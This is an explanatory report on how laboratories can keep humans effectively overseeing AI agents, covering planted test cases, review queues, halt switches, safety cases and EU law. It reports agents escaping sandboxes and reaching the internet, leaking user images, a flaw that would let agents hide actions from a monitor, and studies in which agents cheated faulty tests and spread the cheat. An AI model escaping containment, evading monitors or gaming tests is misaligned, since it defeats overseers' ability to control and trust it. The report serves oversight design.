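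Airports have long tested screeners with images of fictitious weapons, a method called threat image projection that Pistillo and colleagues offer as a model for AI companies. Besides measuring screeners' performance, the planted images make threats less rare, which should counteract the tendency to judge every bag harmless. Screeners also learn immediately whether they were right, which they would otherwise almost never find out, because hardly any real bag contains a bomb.

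To judge individual screeners fairly, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results until the sample is large enough, and drawing the images from a large library that represents the items screeners have to find. Assessments also need to account for the difficulty of each image, which depends partly on the angle of the object and how much else is in the bag. Otherwise, an airport could rate a screener as poor because they were shown a run of difficult images.

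The laboratory would soon have the same problem. If it sends ten planted actions a day through the monitor, and staff read flags at random, only about 40 reach a person in a month, or ten for each of four reviewers. If a reviewer catches eight of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, which is too wide a range to justify praising or retraining them.

It would be better to test the reviewers separately by putting planted cases straight into their queue, in addition to the planted actions that go through the monitor. Ten a day would take up 5% of the 200 daily reviews and give each of the four reviewers 75 cases a month. If a reviewer caught 60 of them, their true catch rate would plausibly be between about 69% and 88%.

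Planted cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied the problem that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the test. If the laboratory's planted records all named a project that did not exist, reviewers would learn to recognise the project, and their scores would be poor evidence of how well they catch real harm. Staff should build planted cases from real records and check that reviewers can pick them out only by the harm. The system should identify each case as planted as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, so that nobody halts the agents over a deletion that never happened.

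### Time, independent agreement and the raw record

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Signals in the Noise* that operators review less critically as agents prove useful, and that detecting this requires watching how people respond rather than what the agent does. Planted cases test people's responses directly but take a lot of work to make. A laboratory can collect other measures from every case, or from a small share of them.

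Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. The laboratory should measure how long a reviewer actively works on a case, not how long the case waits. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell, so a manager who looked only at the delay might have thought that reviewers were becoming more careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that do not rise when cases become more complex. Time per case can reveal reviews that were too short to be done properly, but it cannot confirm that longer ones were.

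The time a reviewer needs depends on how much there is to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five agents asked to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log contained 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take about half an hour. A reviewer would get through about 480 words in two minutes, or about 80 in 20 seconds.

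Reviewers who don't have time to read the record will rely on the result or a summary, and either can hide a fault. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached the answer.

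A record written by the agent may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, one participant asked an agent to order a pizza and side dishes. The log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A reviewer therefore needs to look at what the agent changed, such as the file, the data or the cart.

A reviewer need not read everything. The lead researcher in the biology laboratory used a simple plot showing the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs should alternate when a fly walks, so if they do not, the analysis has gone wrong. But the plot cannot reveal every error. If an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one, every label can shift by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. Checks like this are quick because someone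 who knows the subject has chosen what to look at, but they cover only what that person thought of.

The laboratory can log how often reviewers open the original record before deciding. It can also plant some cases in which the summary sounds harmless and the record does not. If reviewers catch most other planted cases but miss these, they are judging the summary rather than the record.

Another useful measure is how often two reviewers agree independently. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential second review, in which one person checks another's decision, from a parallel one, in which two people judge the same case without knowing each other's verdict. Only parallel review can measure independent agreement, and the laboratory should hide the monitor's score from both reviewers. The overall agreement rate is nearly useless when harm is rare, because two reviewers who each stopped 1% of actions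 at random would still agree on about 98% of them. It is better to measure agreement only on the actions that at least one reviewer stopped.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many harmful actions both reviewers missed. Suppose one correctly stops 12 harmful actions, the other stops 10, and 8 are the same. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer finds two-thirds of all harmful actions, there were about 15. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so they missed about one. If only 3 were the same, the estimate would be 40, and they would have found 19 and missed 21. This assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. The estimate will be too low if they tend to miss the same cases, as they may if both learned what harm looks like from the monitor's flags.

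Collecting such data is slow. If staff read 20 flags a day in parallel and 0.9% of flags are harmful, they need about twelve weeks to find 15 harmful actions. Low agreement can also mean that the question is hard. The safety researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed before discussion, and inattention is an unlikely explanation.

A monthly check could combine the measures as follows.

| Measure | What to record | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
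|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Active minutes, by length and difficulty of the case | Long cases take no longer than short ones | The screen already shows the decisive fact |
| Overturn rate | Share of agents' actions that reviewers stop | A fall with no change in the agents or tasks | The agents have improved |
| Independent agreement | Overlap between actions that two people stop | Little overlap | The cases are matters of opinion |
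| Planted cases | Catches and wrongly stopped harmless cases, by type of harm | Falling catches, or one type that nearly everyone misses | The new cases are harder |
| Use of the record | Share of cases in which the reviewer opens the original | Verdicts based only on summaries | The summaries contain the necessary evidence |

If the overturn rate falls but reviewers still catch most planted cases, the agents are probably doing less harm of the kinds tested. If reviewers also catch fewer planted cases, they have probably stopped reading properly.

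### What helps reviewers

Training seems to help if it includes the machine's failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw an automated system fail during training later showed less automation bias. The laboratory could begin each new reviewer's training with harmful actions that its monitor scored as harmless. Reviewers can also record a verdict before they see the score, as some radiologists do with AI suggestions. This takes longer, and reviewers of flagged actions already know that the monitor rated the action as suspicious.

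Limits on continuous work are sensible, but the right length is uncertain. The EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that this limit is in place even though little is known about how performance changes over time, and that many airports would find longer sessions practical. If the laboratory copied the rule, a reviewer would read ten cases at two minutes each and then do something else. The 200 daily reviews would take 20 such sessions, or five for each of four people. The laboratory could use its planted cases to test whether reviewers catch a smaller share of them after 20 minutes, or after 40.

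An AI system's explanations can help or hinder human review. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when an AI system gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites work that found explanations can reduce automation bias if the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to use it. A monitor's explanation may therefore help a reviewer or persuade them to accept the monitor's mistake, and the laboratory has to test which happens with its own cases.

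New interfaces can have the same drawback. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies with 12 participants each. Among three ways of summarising an agent's work, a list of the task's requirements helped participants find the most errors and a flowchart of the process the fewest. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The final interface made participants faster but hardly more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old interface. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a laboratory that asked only whether reviewers liked a new interface, or felt surer of their verdicts, could adopt one that made them worse at finding errors.

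Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Neither group tested these measures on people overseeing agents. The measures are plausible and need fairly few resources, and a laboratory that uses planted cases could try them with half of its reviewers first. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody review work if they would benefit from its approval. At the laboratory, that would rule out a researcher who needs the agents' results by Friday.

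Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may use the data for other purposes, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people work to satisfy it. To meet a minimum time per case, reviewers can leave the record open while they do something else, and to meet a quota of overturned decisions, they can stop a few harmless actions a day. Planted cases are harder to pass without careful review if they look real and include harmless ones, because reviewers then have to tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

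## Keeping the power to stop agents and change the rules

A reviewer could recognise every harmful action and still review each one too late to prevent it. The reviewer's power depends on whether the laboratory holds an action until a person approves it, lets the monitor block it, or lets it go ahead and has somebody review it afterwards.

| Arrangement | What a person can still prevent | What a person can reverse | What a person can only learn from |
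|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for approval | The action itself | Actions approved by mistake, if anyone can undo them | Permanent damage from actions the system did not hold |
| The monitor blocks | Further attempts by the same agent | A mistaken block, by letting the action go ahead | Permanent damage from actions the monitor let through |
| Review afterwards | Later actions of the same kind | Damage that someone can still undo | Damage that nobody can undo |

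A monitor that blocks actions does not have to wait for a person. If the laboratory has too few reviewers, flagged actions stay blocked, so it loses work but flagged harm does not get through. Most of the lost work would be harmless, since nearly all flags are false alarms.

An organisation can also combine blocking with human judgement. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses an agent's session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The misbehaviour they missed was all of low severity. But the user, who can overrule the monitor, is also waiting for the agent's work.

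### What happens while a flag waits

The laboratory's agents take 100,000 actions a day, or about 70 a minute. If flagged actions go ahead at once and each flag waits 45 minutes in a queue, about 3,100 actions happen before anyone reads the flag. Another 140 happen during the two minutes the reviewer spends on the case. If the reviewer then halts all the agents, about 40 more happen in the 35 seconds the switch takes to work. A laboratory that wants to react sooner should therefore shorten the queue before it spends money on a faster switch.

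Most of those actions are harmless. With ten harmful actions a day, 3,100 actions would include 0.3 harmful ones on average. But the average is misleading if harmful actions come in runs, because an agent that has started deleting the wrong directory will probably keep going. If 100 agents share the work equally, the flagged agent takes about 31 actions while its flag waits. The laboratory could suspend only that agent until somebody reads the flag. At 200 flags a day, each agent would lose about an hour and a half of its working day.

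Deciding what to do about an alert can take longer than the alert waits for review. When an OpenAI agent reached the live internet in September 2026, a person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but the run continued for two and a half more hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, and that staff were then confused about whether it should have. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts, staff were about two hours late. At the laboratory's pace, agents would take more than 8,000 actions in that time.

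Whether such a delay matters depends on how quickly the harm develops. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July break-in at Hugging Face through its newer monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even a response as slow as the one in September would have come in time to prevent the breach.

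Other harms leave no such interval. Clubic's *Après un nouvel incident, OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had sent 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users to outside hosting services. OpenAI could ask the hosts to delete the images, but it could not undo the disclosure or be sure nobody had copied them.

### Why irreversible actions need approval first

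Let *H* be the harm an action does, *c* the chance that a reviewer recognises it as harmful, and *u* the share of the harm that people can undo afterwards. If the reviewer sees the action before it takes effect, the expected harm is *H*(1 − *c*). If they see it afterwards, the expected harm is *H*(1 − *cu*). When people cannot undo any of the harm, *u* is zero and reviewing the action afterwards leaves the expected harm at *H*, however accurate the reviewer is.

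If a share *b* of such actions is harmful, holding them for approval saves this much per action on average, compared with reviewing them afterwards:

*bcH*(1 − *u*).

The laboratory should hold an action for review if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the wait. Suppose one deletion in 10,000 would destroy work worth $200,000, and reviewers recognise 90% of such deletions. If nobody can restore the files, holding a deletion saves $18 on average. A 45-minute wait costs about $3 if the agent stands idle and costs $4 an hour to run, which is what the research agents of Chen and colleagues cost. If backups can restore 99% of the loss, the saving falls to 18 cents and the wait is no longer worthwhile.

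The case for approval also depends on how attentive the reviewer is. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like them, holding an irreversible deletion for review would save $2.72, slightly less than the wait costs. For the most serious harms, even a careless reviewer may be worth the delay, but the laboratory would do better to remove the agents' permission to take actions that could cause them.

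OpenAI uses a similar criterion to choose which dangerous capabilities to prepare for. One of the conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that the risk be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that correction afterwards would come too late.

A laboratory cannot have staff approve every action that looks irreversible. Its agents may alter original data 2,000 times a day, ten times what staff can review. But the laboratory can make most of those changes reversible by keeping every deleted or overwritten file for 30 days. Staff then need to approve only the actions that remain irreversible, such as sending data outside the laboratory or emptying the store of old files. If agents request 40 such actions a day, the approvals take 80 minutes. Staff also have only 30 days to discover a harmful deletion before it becomes permanent.

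Sometimes waiting for permission does permanent damage. An agent that notices another program overwriting the only copy of some data should not have to wait 45 minutes for permission to stop that program. People can approve such emergency measures beforehand, provided the measures are easy to undo.

### OpenAI's pause and the controls that followed

OpenAI stopped the September training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) dates the pause to September 20 through October 1. The fault had allowed one agent limited access to the internet, but the pause was much broader because the fault had also undermined the argument for running the other models.

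That argument was a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Business Standard reports that it assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could in fact reach the internet. Monitoring did raise an alert within 15 minutes of the incident, but Clubic reports that OpenAI later found other outside connections in its logs that it had classed as less serious than they were. One of OpenAI's detectors had a setting that excluded the environment involved.

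OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It also abandoned the model, even though training had already penalised the behaviour. OpenAI thus reversed an early choice about as completely as an organisation can, after one incident that did little apparent damage.

In November, OpenAI introduced a central halt system called Control Room. As Raj describes it, every research job receives an identifier, and each time the job asks a model for output, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission. A researcher or a monitoring system can withdraw that permission, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, no research job gets any output. OpenAI put the switch where the models run, and does not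 rely on each program to stop itself, because researchers constantly change their own programs.

The switch cuts off the model but not the rest of the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may keep running without further output. A deletion script that an agent started before the halt could presumably finish, so a laboratory would also need a way to kill running commands. CIOL also notes that the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to stop, and that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a halt.

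In September, the decision had been the slowest step. OpenAI's system now automatically stops the work and calls security staff if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Letting a machine stop other machines seems safe if only people can restart the agents, because a mistaken halt loses some hours of work, while a mistaken restart could repeat the harm.

OpenAI also tests its containment continually. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that such tests during the pause found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. These tests check the boundary around the agents, which could have a hole in it even if a monitor flagged every planted deletion.

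Safety reviews before release have stopped at least one model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did not stay within its authorisation or report its work to users well enough. This decision protected the public, but a release review comes too late to prevent anything that happens during training. OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet rely on models to behave well then, so it depends more on containment and monitoring. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought fully carrying out OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be a great improvement but was not sure it would be enough.

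### Why rejecting one action may not stop the next

Agents that share files and messages can learn from a harmful action even after a reviewer has rejected it, so blocking or reversing the action may not end its effects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

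The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They had instructions not to bypass the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent could submit an honest solution and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

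Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the code. The reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, but the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them there (34%) still cheated. That rate is far below the 94% among agents who saw accepted cheats and far above the 7% among agents working alone, although the three figures come from different experiments. Correcting the record after a cheat had been accepted was less effective. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

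Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat gives agents permission through its acceptance label and a working method through its code. Rejecting the cheat withdraws the permission, but everyone can still read the method.

If this holds for other kinds of work, a reviewer who blocks one action corrects only that action. Suppose a laboratory agent finds that it can pass a quality check by leaving out failed runs, and records this in a file that 20 other agents read. A reviewer blocks the agent's result. If a third of the other agents copied the method, that would be about seven more cases, and the monitor might catch some of them, each separately. The reviewer also has to correct the file and fix the quality check so that agents can't pass it by leaving out failed runs.

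In the study, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one agent had already cheated and nobody objected. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But a single warning was much less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat. In that case 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the system had not labelled the cheat. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see, and warning the team before the work is accepted.

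Restarting the agents may help too. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Stopping the agents and starting fresh ones could therefore remove most of an influence that would remain if single actions were blocked.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The 34% therefore can't be applied to a real laboratory. Vaid also did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread, which is the remedy a laboratory would most want to know about.

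There are signs of the same process in less artificial settings. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that misbehaviour seems to have spread between agents through a shared message board, but that the size of the effect is unclear because the agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The technology site tbreak reports on a Google DeepMind study in which agents genuinely solved 37 problems before one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and agents used it to help clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, and some audited the false solutions or warned others, but they had no way to stop it. With a 45-minute queue, a reviewer would have opened the first flag 18 minutes after the last problem was cleared.

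### Putting the early choices on a list

The September incident began with false assumptions, and the spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments began with a faulty test. In both cases, correcting individual actions would have left the cause in place. To pass the revisability test, a laboratory has to know which early choices its arrangement depends on, and somebody has to check those choices while the agents run.

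OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that structured safety documentation should be required before any such training run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, since models develop unexpected abilities and are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. A smaller organisation can start with a list of what it is taking for granted. For the laboratory, the list might look like this:

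| Assumption | Owner | Expires after | Events that force a fresh look | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags about 90% of planted examples | Monitoring engineer | 30 days | New agent, task, monitor or instructions; 9 misses in 30 planted examples | Hold sensitive actions and retest |
| Agents cannot reach the internet | Security lead | 7 days | Any outside connection; a change to the network | Halt all agents |
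| Somebody reads each flag within 45 minutes | Head of review | 7 days | A longer queue | Run fewer agents |
| A halt stops all output within 35 seconds | Operations lead | 30 days | A late or failed halt | Stop work until a drill succeeds |
| Staff can restore any deleted file for 30 days | Data manager | 30 days | A failed restoration; new storage | Hold all deletions for approval |

An owner is one named person who must either renew the assumption with fresh evidence or report that it no longer holds. Without an owner, the engineers and the reviewers may each leave the check to the other. The expiry date also needs a consequence, or busy people will put off the check. The laboratory could make the agents' permission to work depend on renewal. OpenAI already requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses agents. A halt system that checks each job's permission could presumably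 refuse any job whose safety case had expired.

Reviewing the rules only on fixed dates is too slow. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally reviews its governance framework at least every 12 months, and must update it if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. The requirement to update after such changes is likely to matter more than the yearly review. GPT-6.1 Astra would have followed GPT-6 Astra within about a month, so the agent could change several times between yearly reviews, and any of those changes might cause trust in the monitor to lapse.

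Triggers are more useful if they are set as numbers before anyone knows the results. The laboratory plants 10 examples a day, or 30 in three days. If the monitor's recall is still 90%, the chance that it misses nine or more of the 30 is about 0.2%. If recall has fallen to 50%, the chance is over 99%. A rule requiring a review after nine or more misses in three days would therefore detect a drop that large within days, and checking every three days would give a false alarm only about once in four years. The rule would be less likely to detect a small decline, or a decline in catching a kind of harm that makes up only a few of the planted examples.

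Some triggers have to be general, such as a failure that nobody had thought to test for. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. It suspended access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more control.

### Authority to stop despite the cost

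A list of assumptions is of little use if nobody is willing to act when one fails. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that companies' policies include conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policies. These commitments leave open who may act in the middle of the night. At the laboratory, any reviewer on duty should be able to halt the agents or lower the threshold so that the system flags more actions. Restarting the agents or raising the threshold again should require some new evidence and approval from the owner of the relevant assumption.

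Even when nobody stops work, lowering the threshold can produce more flags than staff can read. If flags rise from 200 a day to 400, staff can read only half of them, and the rest either wait in a growing queue or go unread. The laboratory could instead run half as many agents. At 50,000 actions a day, the lower threshold would produce about 200 flags, and staff could read them all. But the agents would do half as much research, so the person who makes this decision should not be the one who has promised the results.

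A short halt is cheap for the laboratory. At $4 an hour each, 100 idle agents cost $800 in two hours, plus any setback to the research from the delay. OpenAI's costs are much larger. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and says its stricter security requirements have brought great cost and delay. In August it had already paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. This shows that a company can stop valuable work, but OpenAI acted after a break-in at another company and early evidence that its next model might be dangerous. Stopping is harder when the only reason is a bad result on one planted test and a deadline is near.

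### Letting outsiders test the assumptions

The owner of an assumption may have reasons to keep believing it, so the laboratory should also let outsiders test the list. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have examined OpenAI in this way. According to 日本時事新聞, they published their own reports on the July break-in. They also carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026.

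The pilot review found several new vulnerabilities. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. A laboratory that relies on a monitor assumes that the agents' actions are visible to it. That is about the most important assumption on the list, and an outsider's check showed it to be false.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the repairs. Assessors with access and a right to publish can find a fault and tell others about it, but the company still has to fix it and decide whether its agents keep running in the meantime. If the laboratory brings in its own assessors, it should agree a publication deadline with them before they begin. Some delay is reasonable because a report on an unfixed security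 hole could help an attacker, but an indefinite delay would let the laboratory keep using an assumption it knew to be false. The laboratory should also invite the assessors back to test each repair, and require approval for the affected actions until they have tested it.

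## What the law accepts and who answers for a missed action

A laboratory that keeps checking its own assumptions may still have to meet legal requirements for human oversight. The most detailed are in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Data protection law in the EU and the United Kingdom adds a separate test for automated decisions about people. None of these laws mentions trusted monitors, so we can only infer how they apply when a monitor flags an action or does not flag one.

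### Article 14, clause by clause

The first paragraph binds the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. The provider must design the system so that natural persons, the legal term for human beings, can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A provider that tested its system thoroughly but gave nobody a way to watch it in operation would not comply, nor would one whose system only another model could oversee.

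Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Losing a year's research data would be a disaster for the laboratory, but it is not obviously a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The third paragraph requires measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build these measures in, or identify them and leave the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement them. Nothing in the paragraph limits them to human activity, so an automated monitor can presumably be one of them. If Claude Code were a high-risk system, its classifier would be a built-in measure. It is less clear whether a monitor that the laboratory chose without instruction from the provider would count. Article 26,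 on deployers' duties, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but that freedom is for carrying out the measures the provider indicated.

The fourth paragraph lists five things overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. If the laboratory's agents were a high-risk system, the two versions would probably compare as follows.

| Overseers must be able to | Fixed version | Revised version |
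|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Doubtful, since they see only what the monitor flags | Better, since random samples and planted tests can reveal other anomalies |
| (b) Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on AI output | Possible through training, but nobody measures it | Planted cases show how often reviewers accept a mistake |
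| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Only if they can open the original record | Only if they can open the original record |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | For flagged actions | For any action they find, and for the agents as a whole |
| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | They can block a flagged action but cannot halt the agents | Yes |

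Baum and colleagues present a theory of advance oversight. They match its conditions to four of these five abilities, all except (b), and conclude that such oversight is compatible with Article 14. They leave open whether an organisation that fails to meet the conditions also breaks the law, because the measures the article requires depend on each system's risk and context.

The article's last paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, border and asylum uses. The legislators required human approval of every result for only this kind of system. Other high-risk systems may therefore, it seems, act without such approval, as the laboratory's agents do about 99,800 times a day, provided that people can oversee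 the whole effectively.

### Whether a monitor can replace the person

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation may therefore use a monitor as an oversight tool, but cannot appoint it as the overseer. The fixed version also has trouble meeting the authority requirement, because its reviewers cannot change the threshold or halt the agents. If the laboratory has assigned oversight to nobody else, it would probably fail to meet Article 26, however good its monitor was.

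Deployers must also monitor the system's operation in line with the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think its use presents a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. At the laboratory's pace, six months of logs would cover about 18 million actions, nearly all of them unflagged. People can search these logs for harm the monitor missed, but neither article requires anyone to sample them.

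Neither article specifies how much of the monitoring people must do themselves, so any limit has to come from the requirement that oversight be effective. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that its oversight rules suit agents poorly because agents are meant to work largely without people. One of their examples is an agent that ran an office vending machine for Anthropic. It did much better in the company's own offices once it had improved models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent as its "CEO", but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A deployer who relied on the results from Anthropic's offices would have badly misjudged how effective the AI supervisor was at the Journal.

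### Which agents the Act covers, and when

The laboratory may not have to comply with any of this, because its agents may not be high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose falls in a listed area such as recruitment, credit or the administration of justice. Agents that write code and run experiments usually fit neither description. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

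Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on a system's intended purpose. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its purpose. An organisation that uses an ordinary agent for a high-risk purpose of its own can take on the provider's duties. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement does not affect classification under the draft guidelines. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) similarly reports that employment tools are judged by their actual influence, even where a person formally decides. If the laboratory's agents began ranking job applicants, its 200 daily reviews would help it comply but would not take the agents out of the high-risk class.

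The same article lists tools that evaluate employees' performance as typical high-risk systems. An AI tool that graded the laboratory's reviewers on planted cases might therefore be high-risk even though the agents they review are not. A spreadsheet that counts the planted cases they catch is presumably not an AI system. The monitor itself is less likely to be high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. That could describe a monitor that protects files, but the monitor would be high-risk on that ground only if it were also part of a regulated product or of critical infrastructure.

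Two research exemptions may also apply. Article 2(6) of the Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that the laboratory built only to do science probably qualifies, but a general-purpose coding agent that it bought probably does not. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. This should cover experiments on an unfinished agent. But the Act counts an organisation's own use as putting a system into service, so the exemption probably ends once staff rely on the agent for their daily work, even inside the laboratory.

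The high-risk rules do not apply to anyone yet. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. An organisation that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but by October the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that most systems already in use on the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Agents may change models every few weeks, so what counts as a significant change could matter more to their users than the date.

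The Commission's guidelines, which *AI In HR* still described as drafts in November, deal only with classification and are not binding, so they will not settle how much a monitor may do. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the action is a decision about a person

Suppose the laboratory does let its agents reject job applications. The monitor scores each rejection, staff read the flagged ones, and the others go out unread.

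Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to contest the decision and have a human intervene. A rejection that two models examined and no person read looks like a solely automated decision, even if people read a sample of other rejections.

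The law is less clear about a flagged rejection. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency would escape the rule and the bank could not explain how the agency had reached the score.

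By the same reasoning, if reviewers confirm nearly every rejection that the agents propose, the agents' assessment of the applicant may legally count as the decision, even though a person signed the rejection. The monitor's flag is further from being a decision about the applicant, because it rates the agent's action. Applying the ruling to the assessment or the flag is an inference, since the case concerned a score that one company passed to another.

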